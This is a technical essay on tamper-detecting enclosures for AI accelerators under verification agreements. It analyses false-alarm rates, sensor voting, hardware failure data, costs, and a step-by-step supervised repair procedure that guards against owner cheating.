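All of these procedures begin when someone notices the trip. Some HSMs record it in a log, and Thales' *Comparison of Destruction/Denial Actions* lists the messages administrators can search for. But a log on a machine the suspect controls is little help, and an attacker can block an alarm message by unplugging the network cable.

The regular "all OK" signal that Petrie and Aarne suggest avoids both problems. The guarantee processor could sign each signal with the key that a trip erases, so a trip would stop the signals without any message from the tamper circuit. The verifier should include a fresh random number in each request, or the owner could record signals and replay them later.

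Thales' network HSMs respond similarly to lost communication. When someone opens the appliance, the HSM inside stops communicating. The system raises an "offline" alarm within 30 seconds and restarts if it can't reach the HSM for five minutes, according to Thales' *HSM Tamper Behavior*.

The operator of an AI site must choose how often to send the signal and how many missed signals to tolerate. If each accelerator sends one signal per minute and three misses raise an alarm, staff would learn of a trip within about three minutes. Guards who met the SL5 draft's five-minute limit would then arrive within about eight minutes of the trip. At that rate, the verifier would have to check about 16,700 signatures per second for a million accelerators, or about 230 if each rack of 72 sent a single signal.

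A missing signal can also mean a power cut or a broken cable, so the parties need a deadline for the owner to restore the signal or present the device for inspection. If the owner does neither by then, the verifier should treat the accelerator as opened. An attacker who copies the signing key without causing a trip can keep sending the signal, so they won't be detected this way.

Other accelerators can also monitor the signal. If they replace their shared session keys as soon as a partner's signal is missing, an intruder who saved the old keys can't read anything sent afterwards.

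## Keeping false alarms rare enough for a large fleet

An enclosure erases its keys or ruins its chips whether someone has drilled through the wall or a battery has run flat. A bank with ten hardware security modules can tolerate an occasional false alarm, but an AI company with thousands of enclosures would have them every year. The specification therefore needs to set a maximum false-alarm rate.

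### What sets enclosures off by accident

Among the causes of false alarms, HSM makers document temperature and weather best. IBM's *PCI-X Cryptographic Coprocessor (FC 4764, 4806; CCIN 4764)* gives environmental limits for the 4764, a successor to the 4758, and warns that exceeding them can trip the sensors and permanently ruin the card. In storage, the air pressure must stay between 700 and 1,039 millibars. Air pressure at sea level can exceed the upper limit during strong high-pressure weather, and the pressure in a sealed tray would exceed it if the air inside warmed from 20 to 60°C.

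Immler and colleagues consider battery-powered monitoring more likely to raise false alarms in transit, where peak temperatures and vibration often exceed those of normal operation. IBM allows −34 to 60°C when shipping the newer 4769 card but only 5 to 40°C in operation. The card has no X-ray sensor, so a customs X-ray can't trigger a false alarm, but the card also can't sense an X-ray attack on its memory.

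The evidence on vibration is mixed. Entrust's *Physical Security* says that moving or shaking an nShield Connect does not trip its tamper detection. Thales tests its HSMs against the extremes of shipping but doesn't normally specify operating limits for vibration and shock, because it expects customers to keep them in offices and data centres. Payment terminals, which have similar protection, seem more delicate. Trybe's *Best practice to maintain the performance of your Adyen terminals* asks staff not to shake, swing or drop them. An AI rack stays in place, but its pumps may expose it to vibration for years.

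A battery can cause a trip if it runs down or is handled carelessly. On the 4764, any drop in battery voltage counts as tampering, and touching the circuits with a metal tool can cause such a drop. Thales' *Tamper Events* says that Luna network HSMs keep their contents after most trips by default, but always lose them when the battery is removed or exhausted. Some of Entrust's HSMs have backup batteries in the fan tray, with a guaranteed reserve of at least three years. If a technician removes that tray while the mains power is off, they have one hour to fit a new one before the HSM trips.

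The sensing circuit can also fail with age. Thales' *HSM Alarm Codes* lists codes for a failed clock in the tamper circuit and for trips of "indeterminate cause", and Entrust treats a sensor failure as a tamper event. Makers have little choice but to treat failures this way, because an attacker could otherwise start by breaking the sensor.

Routine maintenance can trigger a false alarm. On one Luna appliance, a technician can safely clean the air filter, but Thales warns that opening the fan panel behind it registers as tampering.

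In a tray, a drop of coolant between two mesh tracks could look like an attacker's short circuit. HSM manuals don't cover coolant leaks because the modules have no coolant. The closest field evidence comes from ROLLER, which lists spilled liquid and trapped dust among the causes of tamper errors on its card terminals.

No maker appears to publish how often its devices trip by accident. Stripe presumably knows its rate, since it has to replace every card reader that trips, but its support page doesn't give one. The experience of HSM customers is little help, because at a rate of 1 percent per year, a bank with ten cards would see about one false trip in a decade and think the cards reliable. At the same rate, a fleet of 12,500 enclosures would have about 125 false trips a year.

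### What false trips would cost

Suppose a company has 100,000 accelerators, and each enclosure has a 0.1 percent chance per year of a false trip. The table compares enclosures of eight accelerators with racks of 72, using these assumed prices:

- An accelerator with its share of the server costs $50,000, and an hour of its time is worth $5.
- After a trip that only erases keys, inspection and re-provisioning take three days and cost $5,000 in labour.
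- Each trip interrupts a training run on 10,000 accelerators, which then has to repeat half an hour of work.

| | Eight per enclosure | 72 per rack |
|---|---|---|
| Enclosures | 12,500 | 1,389 |
| False trips per year | 12.5 | 1.4 |
| Accelerators affected per year | 100 | 100 |
| **Disablement:** replacement hardware | $5 million | $5 million |
| **Zeroization:** idle accelerators | $36,000 | $36,000 |
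| **Zeroization:** labour | $62,500 | $7,000 |
| **Zeroization:** repeated training | $312,500 | $35,000 |
| **Zeroization:** total | $411,000 | $78,000 |

If false alarms disable the accelerators, the average loss is the same for both enclosure sizes, but yearly losses vary much more with racks. With eight-chip enclosures, most years would bring between 70 and 130 lost accelerators. With racks, about one year in four would pass without a loss, and about one in six would bring three or more false alarms, disabling at least 216 accelerators. The company would need whole spare racks, or a contract to get them quickly.

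The $5 million is 0.1 percent of the fleet's $5 billion value, or 0.5 percent over five years. The five-year figure is a quarter to a half of the 1–2 percent that Petrie and Aarne would typically allow for the whole system. Zeroization costs much less, and with small enclosures most of that cost comes from interrupting large training runs.

The table understates losses in racks because it assumes the same false-alarm rate for every enclosure, regardless of size. If the rate were instead proportional to sensing area, a rack with 9 m² would trip about 11 times as often as a four-chip tray with 0.8 m². At 0.1 percent per tray, the company would lose 100 accelerators a year if it used trays and about 1,100 if it used racks. The real ratio is probably between 1 and 11, since a rack needs more mesh than a tray but not 11 times as many batteries or clocks.

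A specifier can calculate the required reliability from the losses the fleet is allowed. If the fleet may lose 1 percent of its accelerators over five years, and false disablement may account for a tenth of that, then false disablement may take out 0.02 percent of the accelerators per year, or 20. The enclosures would have to be five times as reliable as those in the table.

### Three errors in a trillion readings

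A sensor that takes ten readings a second takes about 315 million a year. If the readings are independent and one bad reading is enough for a trip, a 0.1 percent chance of a false trip per year allows an error probability of

0.001 / 315,000,000 ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹²

per reading, or about 3 in a trillion.

If the noise followed a bell curve, the designer would have to set the threshold about 6.9 standard deviations from the normal value. At 6 standard deviations, each enclosure would trip falsely about once every three years, which adds up to nearly 3,900 false trips a year across the 12,500 enclosures.

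Waiting for several bad readings in a row seems to make false alarms easy to control. If three are required and errors are independent, an error rate of about one in 7,000 readings is tolerable. The wait adds only about a fifth of a second, which is acceptable against hand tools but not against explosive cutters.

Real errors come in bursts. For example, fans starting up shifted the radio readings in tests by Staat and colleagues and by Shaygan Tabar and colleagues. A disturbance that lasts a minute can spoil 600 readings in a row, so requiring three bad readings in a row before raising an alarm would not prevent a false alarm.

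The designer should therefore count disturbances instead of readings. A tray that starts and finishes ten large jobs a day warms and cools 3,650 times a year. To keep the tray's yearly chance of a false alarm within 0.1 percent, the chance of a trip in each cycle has to be below 1 in 3.65 million. An idle tray could produce hundreds of millions of good readings without showing whether the design meets that target, because it doesn't go through these cycles.

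Short trials provide even less evidence. The server test by Staat and colleagues ran for ten days without a false alarm. Even if false alarms are independent, that result only rules out rates above about 110 a year with 95 percent confidence. To show a rate below 0.1 percent a year at the same confidence, a maker would need about 3,000 enclosure-years without a false alarm, for example 3,000 enclosures running for a year.

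### When 99 alarms in 100 are false

If real attacks are a hundred times rarer than false trips and the sensors catch every attack, one alarm in 101 is real. With 12.5 false trips a year, staff would see a real attack about once every eight years, and many of them would have changed jobs by then.

*Locks and Alarms*, another chapter of Anderson's textbook, reports that radar operators perform worse once the false alarm rate exceeds about 15 percent, and that most people who respond to intruder alarms face a higher rate. After three to five false alarms from a site in a year, many police forces won't send a car until a keyholder or the alarm company has checked the site.

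Repeated false alarms do not weaken an enclosure's automatic response, but people still decide whether to send guards, how carefully to inspect a tripped tray, and whether to give it new keys. After dozens of trips caused by dead batteries, a technician may sign off on the next one without checking the enclosure for a hole.

Under a treaty in which the other side expects 12 or 13 innocent trips a year, the owner can open a few enclosures and report them as faults. Chance alone would produce 20 or more trips about one year in 30, so the total would prove little. Inspectors would have to examine every tripped enclosure, which is manageable at this rate but not at 3,900 a year.

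Checking alarms against a second source of evidence can greatly increase the share that are real. If a check clears 99 of the 100 false alarms and keeps the real one, half of the remaining alarms are real. Alarm companies use remote video for this, and many police forces give priority to alarms confirmed that way. For an AI rack, the check could combine camera footage with the enclosure's own record of temperature, battery voltage and which mesh section failed. Inspectors would have to control the cameras themselves, and someone could still turn off the lights before tampering with the rack.

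### Agreement between sensors

Requiring two sensors to agree can remove most random false alarms. Suppose an enclosure has three sensors of different kinds, and each raises one false alarm a year that lasts a minute. If any one sensor can trip the enclosure, false alarms will trip it three times a year. If two sensors have to raise an alarm at the same time, false alarms will trip only about 0.001 percent of enclosures per year.

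This result does not hold when the sensors' false alarms share a cause. If 1 percent of each sensor's false alarms come from something that sets off all three, such as sudden heat, the rate rises to 1 percent per year. That is nearly 900 times the figure for chance coincidences and ten times the target in the fleet example. The sensors should therefore differ in what disturbs them as well as in what they measure. For example, heat affects both a resistive mesh and a reflectometry mesh, so the two are not independent checks.

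Voting among sensors also helps an attacker. If each of three sensors independently detects 90 percent of intrusions, a rule that lets any one of them cause a trip misses 0.1 percent of intrusions, while a two-of-three rule misses 2.8 percent. Under the two-of-three rule, an attacker has to disable only two sensors instead of all three. For this reason, Petrie and Aarne prefer sensors that can each start the response.

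An enclosure can combine the two approaches if it has more than one response. A trigger from any one mesh could erase the keys, which the owner can replace, but disabling the chips would also require a trigger from a second sensor of a different kind. An attacker who defeated that second sensor would keep the chips working but still lose the keys.

### Pausing before erasing

Thales' Luna HSMs already respond to high temperatures in stages. After five minutes at 75°C or above, the HSM raises a warning. At 80°C the hardware holds the HSM in reset until it cools, and an operator can then restart it. Above 88°C the HSM erases its temporary memory and, if the customer has chosen that setting, the data needed to decrypt its stored keys.

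An AI enclosure could pause the accelerators, then erase the keys, and finally disable the chips. The table gives one possible arrangement.

| Signal | First response | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Coolant too hot | Cut the power, keep the keys | Restart after cooling and a check |
| Memory or coolant very cold | Erase the keys | Inspect |
| Unusual radio reading | Pause for up to ten seconds | Erase if it continues |
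| Mesh track cut or shorted | Erase the keys at once | Disable if another kind of sensor agrees |
| Battery running low | Warn weeks ahead | Erase while there is still enough power |
| Liquid on a leak sensor | Cut the power, close the valves | Inspect, with the mesh still active |

Pauses have to be short, because a training run waits for its slowest part. If each of 12,500 enclosures paused once in ten years, there would be 1,250 pauses a year. At the assumed price, a ten-second pause on a 10,000-accelerator run costs about $140, so all the pauses would cost $174,000 a year. If each pause instead forced the run to repeat half an hour of work, the annual cost would be $31 million, far more than the cost of replacing 100 disabled accelerators.

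The temperature steps in an HSM would also be too close together for a large accelerator. Without coolant flow, a Rubin chip could heat by nearly 6°C per second, so it would go from 80 to 88°C in under 1.5 seconds. The circuit has to cut the power at the first step, and the limits for erasing keys should depend on sensors that the chip can't heat so quickly.

A pause before erasure gives an attacker more time. Ten seconds is enough to push a probe through an existing hole while the keys are still in memory. The system should therefore pause only for ambiguous signals, and it should erase the keys if the signal continues or the sensor stops working.

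### Correcting for temperature

Many false alarms would disappear if the circuit allowed for how a mesh normally behaves when warm. *Tamper detection system* (Wade and Hafemann, 2018), a patent assigned to the payments company Square, describes a card reader that does this. The reader records how the voltage on a protective track changes with temperature, humidity or air pressure, and sets a new alarm threshold for that device. It can also compare itself with nearby readers, and in one version it turns off a track that is prone to false alarms.

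The temperature correction for an AI tray would have to be precise. Warming a 10 × 10 cm copper mesh by 0.6°C changes its resistance as much as a short across a 5 × 5 mm patch. A single thermometer can't provide this correction for a panel that is hot near the cold plates and cool at the edges. Comparing the resistance of neighbouring tracks is more promising because they warm up together.

An attacker could abuse thresholds that adjust themselves. Whoever controls the coolant could vary its temperature for weeks until the device treated a wide range as normal. Comparing the device with its neighbours wouldn't help if the same person controlled the whole hall. Repeatedly disturbing one track could also cause the device to turn that track off. For treaty use, the maker should measure the temperature curve at the factory and set fixed limits on any later correction.

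PUF covers have a similar problem, which *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (2022) calls a "dilemma". The system has to correct for environmental changes to avoid losing its key, but it still has to be sensitive to attacks. The more change it can correct, the more damage an attacker may be able to do without destroying the key.

### Turning the sensors off for maintenance

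A maintenance mode prevents the most predictable false alarms by turning off some sensors before a technician starts work. On Entrust's nShield Connect HSM, an operator can turn off tamper detection from the front-panel menu, although Entrust recommends leaving it on. Turning it off returns the HSM to its factory state, so someone who misuses the menu gets an unprotected device that no longer holds any keys.

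That is enough for an HSM but not for an accelerator under an agreement. While the sensors are off, the owner could disconnect the circuit that disables the chip, then close the enclosure and ask for new keys. The mode should therefore require approval from both parties, and people from both should watch the work. *Locks and Alarms* notes that high-value sites have two people maintain and test their alarms. The command must also require someone to be present at the enclosure, or an intruder on the network could turn off every sensor in the building.

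### When a whole hall trips

The fleet calculations so far treat false alarms as independent events. But a failed pump or power supply can affect a whole hall, and a hall with 40 Vera Rubin racks holds 2,880 accelerators. If disablement ruined them all, replacements would cost $144 million at the assumed price.

Such events matter even if they are very rare. A fleet of 100,000 accelerators would fill about 35 halls. If each hall lost its cooling once in ten years, and 1 in 100 of these failures tripped every enclosure in the hall, the company would lose a full hall of accelerators about once in 29 years. That averages 100 accelerators a year, the same number as it loses to separate trips in the earlier example.

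Batteries are another shared cause. If an operator installs thousands of enclosures in one quarter, their batteries may run down in the same quarter years later. Faulty batches of sensors or glue could fail together too. Operators can stagger battery replacements and buy from more than one supplier.

A cooling alarm should never make an enclosure ignore a cut mesh track, even when many enclosures raise alarms at once. A broken pump is a more likely cause than a simultaneous attack on 40 racks, but if enclosures compared alarms and held back their response in such cases, the owner could break a pump on purpose and then open the racks. *Locks and Alarms* describes the same trick in an art gallery, where a thief's smoke grenade sets off the fire alarm, and the burglar alarm then ignores its infrared sensors.

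A pause is also much easier to explain to a treaty partner than an erasure. If 2,880 accelerators lose their keys together, the partner sees all their signals stop and can't tell an accident from the start of a breakout. If the enclosures only cut power to the accelerators, the guarantee processors can run on battery power and keep signing messages that report the temperature and show that the chips are off.

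### Setting off alarms on purpose

A saboteur could cause harm by deliberately triggering the tamper response. A technician with a cordless drill who made one hole a minute could trip 60 racks in an hour. Disablement would ruin 4,320 accelerators worth $216 million. Zeroization would cost about $1.6 million in three days of lost use, plus labour and interrupted work. The same person could damage racks with a hammer, but would probably find it harder to ruin all 72 accelerators in each one before someone noticed.

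A state that fears sabotage has good reason to resist a tamper response that disables its hardware, because a saboteur could trigger it deliberately even if the tamper circuit has no network connection. Requiring two kinds of sensor to detect tampering before the hardware is disabled helps against a hacked cooling system or a single bad sensor. It gives little protection against someone drilling into the enclosure, which should set off both kinds. Only guards, cameras and the two-person rule can limit the damage from that kind of attack.

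An attacker may also trigger alarms to wear down the people who respond. In another gallery example from *Locks and Alarms*, a thief sets off the alarm on a stormy night and hides while the guards search and find nothing. Half an hour later the thief sets it off again, the guards stay inside, and the thief walks in. An owner planning to cheat could cause unexplained alarms over months until the other side accepts wider thresholds or fewer inspections.

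The agreement should discourage that strategy. If a site exceeds its expected number of trips, the owner should have to switch off the affected hardware until both parties find the cause. Entrust applies a similar rule to some of its HSMs. The HSM can go back into service if the customer traces the trip to something harmless, but if nobody can explain the trip, the customer has to destroy the HSM or return it for destruction.

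## Repairing and replacing parts inside a sealed enclosure

Even if an enclosure never trips by accident, the hardware inside it will break down. The maker of a small HSM can replace the whole module, but a rack of 72 accelerators is too expensive to discard over one faulty part.

### How often AI hardware fails

Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) gives one of the few recent failure counts, for a cluster of 504 Nvidia B200 GPUs that trained a large language model in late 2025. The operators recorded 17 failures in 55 days. Five were faults in the links between GPUs, two were memory errors, two were GPUs that dropped off their server's internal connection, and one was a control processor that stopped responding. The other seven were unreachable machines and problems such as slow performance.

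The ten GPU faults correspond to about 13 percent per GPU per year, but with so few events the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 24 percent. Lablup lists resets, reboots and restarts as the remedies for these faults, so this is a rate of faults, not replacements.

Replacement rates are harder to find. The anonymous web page *Terrestrial GPU Annual Failure Rate* estimates that 2.5 to 6 percent of GPUs fail permanently each year and notes that no source reports the rate directly. The 6 percent figure comes from Meta's Llama 3 training run on 16,384 older H100 GPUs, where faulty GPUs caused 148 interruptions in 54 days.

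The same page gives a more useful count from Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. Modern GPUs can replace a bad row of memory with a spare one, but this repair fails when the spare rows run out. Delta's 608 H100s had eight such failures in 146 days, or 3.3 percent per GPU per year. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Delta's staff replace GPUs that repeatedly log this failure. The count covers only memory failures, and with just eight events, the true annual rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 6.5 percent.

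*ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2–5 percent a month at IBM, with many cases needing repair by the vendor. If those are percentages of eight-GPU servers, that is 3 to 7.5 failures a year per 100 GPUs.

Other parts fail too, in proportions that vary by site. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) attributes most server failures in its clusters to power faults, and most GPU-link faults to the switch chips. In Meta's run, power supplies caused only three of 419 unexpected interruptions. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) identifies the main problem in Google's TPU systems as the ordinary computer that manages each group of four accelerators.

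*H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, August 2025) reported that the backplane of copper cables joining the GPUs in Nvidia's GB200 racks was still unreliable after long factory testing. Links to the outside network seem more reliable. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites a failure rate of 0.057 percent a month for such links at Alibaba. At that rate, a rack with 72 of them would have one fail about every two years.

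There seems to be no public field data on how often pumps and couplings fail or coolant leaks. In *Liquid Cooling When Component Failure is Not an Option* (2024), the coupling maker CPC called the reliability of new liquid cooling technology a research gap, and used artificial ageing to predict failure rates. Even low leak rates add up across a rack. If all 27 trays have two couplings each, and each coupling has a 0.1 percent chance of leaking per year, the rack has about a 5 percent chance of a leak each year.

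### What happens if nobody ever opens it

Suppose each accelerator has a 5 percent chance of failing permanently in any year. The chance that all 72 in a rack survive the first year is

0.95⁷² ≈ 0.025,

or 2.5 percent. After four years, the expected number of dead accelerators is

72 × (1 − 0.95⁴) ≈ 13.

The table repeats the calculation with the two measured rates and for smaller enclosures. It treats failures as independent and counts only the accelerators.

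| Yearly failure rate | One board: still working after four years | Eight in a tray: no failure in first year | Eight in a tray: dead after four years | Rack of 72: no failure in first year | Rack of 72: dead after four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3% (Delta, memory only) | 87% | 76% | 1.0 | 9% | 9 |
| 5% (assumed) | 81% | 66% | 1.5 | 2.5% | 13 |
| 13% (Lablup, if every GPU fault were permanent) | 57% | 33% | 3.4 | 0.004% | 31 |

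Lablup's rate is the best recent measurement of GPU faults, but it overstates how often an enclosure would have to be opened, because operators can reset a GPU without opening it. The rates in the first two rows are probably more accurate for an enclosure that allows remote resets.

Even those rates make permanent sealing expensive. At 5 percent a year, an average of 9.6 percent of the accelerators would be out of service over the four years. At 3.3 percent, the average would be 6.4 percent. Patel and Nishball put the full cost of a GB200 rack at about $3.9 million for a large cloud company, so a 9.6 percent loss would be worth about $370,000. Both losses exceed Petrie and Aarne's cost limits of 1–2 percent in typical cases and 5 percent under regulation.

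Sealing each board separately loses the same share of accelerators on average as sealing a tray of eight, but the operator can replace a dead board without disturbing its neighbours. In a sealed tray, the effect of a failure depends on whether the software can keep running on the remaining accelerators. *FailSafe* (2025) presents a system that keeps answering users' requests on an eight-GPU server after some of its GPUs fail. If a job needs all eight, one failure idles the other seven. With 5 percent of accelerators failing each year, only 19 percent of trays would still have all eight working after four years.

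The guarantee processor is a further risk, because the whole enclosure is useless without it. Petrie and Aarne suggest running three from different manufacturers and using the majority output, mainly to protect against back doors. This would also keep the enclosure in service after one processor fails, if the designers let the other two continue.

### Finding faults from outside

Many faults don't justify opening the enclosure. Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings*, analysed maintenance tickets from a ByteDance cluster of more than 1,000 GPUs. Software accounted for 46 percent of the tickets, hardware for 41 percent, and the building and its surroundings for 13 percent.

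Some operators already run GPUs without physical access to them. *Keeping 20,000 GPUs healthy* (Belotti and Chang, 2025) describes how the cloud company Modal remotely checks the more than 20,000 GPUs it rents from other providers. Software continuously reads error logs, temperatures and memory-error counts. Servers that Modal has kept for a week or longer also stop serving customers at least once a week to run tests that load the GPUs and exercise the links between them. If a server fails, Modal takes the whole machine out of service, because resetting a single GPU is complicated and may not help.

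Built-in tests can find errors that these checks miss. Google's Ironwood chips repeat randomly chosen calculations in otherwise idle moments and compare the results. Jouppi and colleagues report that this method found defective chips that had passed every other screening. An enclosure designer should ask for such features before purchase, since nobody can attach test equipment later.

Predicting faults can help operators plan repairs. Sun and colleagues trained software to recognise the signs of four kinds of GPU fault. When it caught a fault, the median warning came 17 to 36 hours ahead, depending on the kind, which is enough time to move work elsewhere and call inspectors. But it caught only 42 percent of memory repair failures and 80 percent of overheating cases, and over a third of the warnings for each were false. ByteDance tuned its production version to give fewer false warnings, and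 80 percent of that version's warnings were correct. Opening enclosures based on warnings alone would still mean opening many healthy ones.

The enclosure should also let the operator reset a single accelerator, or cut and restore its power, without triggering the tamper response. In one incident on Delta, a GPU's control processor failed and only a full reboot could bring the server back. It took 23 hours from the start of the shutdown to the end of the reboot.

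The diagnostic connection crosses the boundary, so it should carry only readings and tests from an agreed list. An owner might fake a fault to get an enclosure opened, for example by restricting coolant flow until a chip overheats. Before approving an opening, the verifier should see a fault record signed inside the boundary and have the guarantee processor repeat the failed test.

### Putting parts that wear out on the outside

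The first way to open the enclosure less often is to keep replaceable parts outside the boundary, as Entrust does with the fans and power supplies of its nShield HSM. Technicians can replace one of the two power supplies while the HSM runs on the other, and tamper detection continues throughout. They have no time limit for changing the fan tray if the HSM is on standby with mains power connected.

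In an AI rack, the best parts to keep outside the sealed enclosure are the power shelves, the coolant pumps and filters, and the cables between trays. Operators already prefer to keep cooling equipment separate. *Consensus and confusion in liquid cooling maintenance* (Davis, 2026) reports that large sites commonly install coolant distribution units outside the rack, with one or two more than they need. The building's own staff can then maintain them without opening a rack.

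This conflicts with putting the coolant unit inside a rack enclosure so that its heat exchanger blocks the route through the pipes. Davis reports that racks with their own coolant unit seldom have a second one, although the unit may contain spare pumps. A designer who puts the unit inside should therefore insist on spare pumps, or accept that the enclosure will sometimes be opened for plumbing repairs. Clogged filters and failed controllers can also stop the cooling, according to Schneider Electric's *Liquid cooling failures in AI data centers* (2026).

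The backplane's unreliability is a reason to enclose individual trays instead of whole racks. If each tray has its own enclosure and encrypts its links, technicians can replace the cables between trays at any time, whereas they would have to open a rack enclosure for every cable repair.

Moving parts outside requires little extra hardware, but each part needs a connection through the wall, and the owner can tamper with any part that is outside. A modified power supply could send voltage glitches, and a modified pump controller could chill the memory, so the enclosure has to filter or monitor whatever those parts supply. The most valuable parts also stay inside, and 10 of the 17 failures Lablup recorded were in the GPUs or the links between them.

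### Sealing in spare accelerators

The second strategy is to install more accelerators than the work requires and stop using those that fail. Petrie and Aarne compare this to solid-state drives, which contain spare memory for the same reason.

The number of spare accelerators needed depends on how long the enclosure must stay closed. If 5 percent fail each year, a rack of 72 loses nearly four annually, so two spares would last about six months. To be 95 percent sure of having 72 working accelerators after four years, the builder would have to start with about 96, a third more. At a failure rate of 3.3 percent, about 88 would be enough. Existing Vera Rubin racks have no room for more than 72, so the buyer would have to plan for fewer working accelerators. At 5 percent, the operator could count on only 53 of the 72 in the fourth year. These figures assume that spares age as fast as the rest.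 Spares that stay switched off may last longer, but the operator should test them regularly.

Nvidia's layout makes it easy to leave out a failed GPU. In the GB300 rack that *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026) describes, each GPU has 18 links, one to each of 18 switch chips. If a GPU fails, the other 71 can still reach each other through every switch. If a switch chip fails, each GPU loses one link, or about 6 percent of its bandwidth within the rack.

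Google's TPUs pass data along a three-dimensional grid in which each chip forwards traffic for others, so a dead chip leaves a hole in the grid. When a chip fails, Google swaps out its whole block of 64 chips, which fills a rack. Optical switches with movable mirrors redirect the connections between blocks. *Morphlux* (2025) points out that a single failed chip can therefore force a large job off an entire rack.

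An Ironwood system has 144 of these blocks. It can run four jobs of 32 blocks each and keep 16 blocks in reserve. If 5 percent of its 9,216 chips failed each year, the system would have a failure roughly every 19 hours. If each failure hit a different block and nobody could repair the blocks, the reserve would be gone in about two weeks. Google's design works because technicians repair the blocks. Jouppi and colleagues also considered putting spare chips and switches in every rack, and estimated that these could take up nearly half the space.

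An owner might falsely declare an accelerator dead to use it in secret. In a sealed enclosure this achieves little, because the accelerator's data still has to pass through the guarantee processor. As a precaution, the guarantee processor could cut power to any accelerator that leaves the working group and require a signed test result before restoring power.

### An authorised opening, step by step

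The third strategy lets technicians open the enclosure under supervision. Resealing it could hide an unauthorised change behind working sensors. The following procedure is for replacing one board in a tray under an agreement between two parties.

1. Stop the work. The operator moves running jobs to other trays, and the guarantee processor signs a final count of the computation it has observed. An owner could use the fault to explain away hours missing from the record. The verifier should compare the final count with earlier ones and with the tray's power readings.

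2. Move or erase the keys. The owner's data keys can go to another intact enclosure in encrypted form. The signing key should never leave. The guarantee processor uses it to sign a notice of the opening and then erases it. The tray then stays switched off for a few minutes at normal temperature so that its memory fades.

3. Record the opening. The record includes the reason, the time, the people present, the serial numbers and the last sensor readings. An owner who has already drilled a hole could ask for a repair to get the damaged panel replaced. Before anyone disarms the sensors, inspectors should therefore check the outside. Entrust's checklist for the nShield is a useful model. It covers whether the holographic seal is genuine and uncut, whether the lid sits flush, and whether any surface or vent shows damage. A central register would also reveal trays that break down suspiciously often.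 *Aurora* (2025) describes such a database at a supercomputer, combining parts lists, software versions, failures and maintenance.

4. Open the tray before witnesses. Both parties approve the command that disarms the tamper response, and technicians discharge any capacitors meant to destroy the chips. Someone could block the inspectors' view or palm a small part. The work should take place on a clear bench, with tools that the inspectors supply and cameras at several angles. The tray should also refuse new keys while it is open. After a trip, an nShield HSM similarly ignores its front-panel buttons until someone closes the lid.

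5. Replace the faulty part and inspect the rest. An owner could supply a doctored board or add a wire that bypasses the guarantee processor. Inspectors can choose the new board at random from a sealed stock, X-ray it, and compare photographs of the open tray with a reference. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests mounting components so that it is obvious if someone has taken them apart and refitted them. Inspectors could then confirm that nobody had moved the parts that did not need repair. A change inside a chip would be much harder to find.

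6. Reseal the tray. The old lid could have a weak spot that the owner prepared earlier, and a thin wire could lie hidden in the joint. The inspectors should fit a new lid from their own stock, examine the joint, and take the old lid away for study. The lid's mesh therefore has to connect through plugs and cannot be potted to the rest of the tray.

7. Test the sensors and enrol them afresh. Enrolling means measuring the closed enclosure and storing the result as the new normal. Any hole or hidden wire present at that moment becomes part of the reference, so the sensors will never report it. Most of the old measurements can help here. A tray needs about 80 mesh sections, and about 35 of them are on the lid. The other 45 should match their previous readings. The inspectors should also simulate a break-in to confirm that the circuit trips, before the tray holds any keys.

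8. Re-provision the tray. The guarantee processor creates a new signing key inside the closed boundary, and the parties certify its public half. An owner might substitute the public key of a different machine that has no enclosure. Inspectors can prevent this by connecting directly to the tray and checking the new key against its serial number. As with the smart cards that restore an nShield HSM's keys, this step should take several people, and they should come from both parties.

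9. Return the tray to service. Someone could exchange it for a doctored copy on the way back to the rack. The regular "all OK" signals should start on the bench and continue on battery power until the tray is running again. A load test would then show whether the repair worked, while the inspectors are still on site.

The most difficult step is the inspection, because a modern board has thousands of components and the inspectors have a few hours. They do not have to catch every change, however. Suppose the owner needs 1,000 altered accelerators and can alter four at each opening. That takes 250 openings. If the inspectors have only a 2 percent chance of noticing each time, the owner's chance of completing all 250 undetected is

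0.98²⁵⁰ ≈ 0.006,

or 0.6 percent. The calculation fails if the owner finds a method that the inspectors can never see. It also offers little comfort against theft, where one opening may be enough.

### What supervised repairs cost

A fleet of 100,000 accelerators with a 5 percent annual failure rate would need about 5,000 repairs a year, or 14 a day. If two inspectors spend four hours on each repair, the fleet would need about 25 full-time inspectors. At an assumed $200,000 each, they would cost $5 million a year. That is 0.1 percent of the fleet's value, assuming $50,000 per accelerator. Permanently sealing the enclosures would leave an average of about $480 million worth of failed hardware out of use over four years.

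Grouping repairs reduces the number of openings. With rack enclosures, the inspectors could open each rack at most once a quarter, and only if something inside had failed. The fleet's 1,389 racks would then need about 3,350 openings a year, and about 0.6 percent of the accelerators would be waiting for repair at any time.

For tray enclosures, it makes more sense to replace the whole sealed tray and open the faulty one in a workshop that both parties control. Technicians in the data centre would never need to open an enclosure, and inspectors could keep their X-ray machines, reference trays and spare lids in one place. Operators already replace whole servers when a part fails; Lablup's cluster, for example, had three spares in addition to its 60 training servers.

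If a tray spent two weeks away, including transport, about 190 (0.8 percent) of the fleet's 25,000 trays would be absent at any time. At the two measured rates, the share would be 0.5 and 2 percent. The operator would need enough spare trays to replace those absent, but this fits within the 1–2 percent budget much better than permanent sealing does. The trays need live sensors and charged batteries during transport.

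*SIGMA* (2025) reports that the time to repair a server in a cluster of about 2,000 accelerators depended mostly on the outside company that serviced the accelerators, so supervision may not be the main cause of delay.

For most AI hardware under an agreement, a sensible plan is to keep pumps, power shelves and cables outside the enclosure, enclose each tray separately, and repair faulty trays in the workshop. A sealed single board is simpler because the operator can replace it without opening an enclosure. Sealing spare parts inside the enclosure is worth the extra hardware mainly at sites where the parties cannot agree on inspectors.

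### Sending faulty parts back to the maker

A broken accelerator is still valuable, and under warranty the owner will want a replacement. Destroying every faulty board on site could cost up to $250 million a year, since the fleet has 5,000 failures a year and each accelerator costs $50,000.

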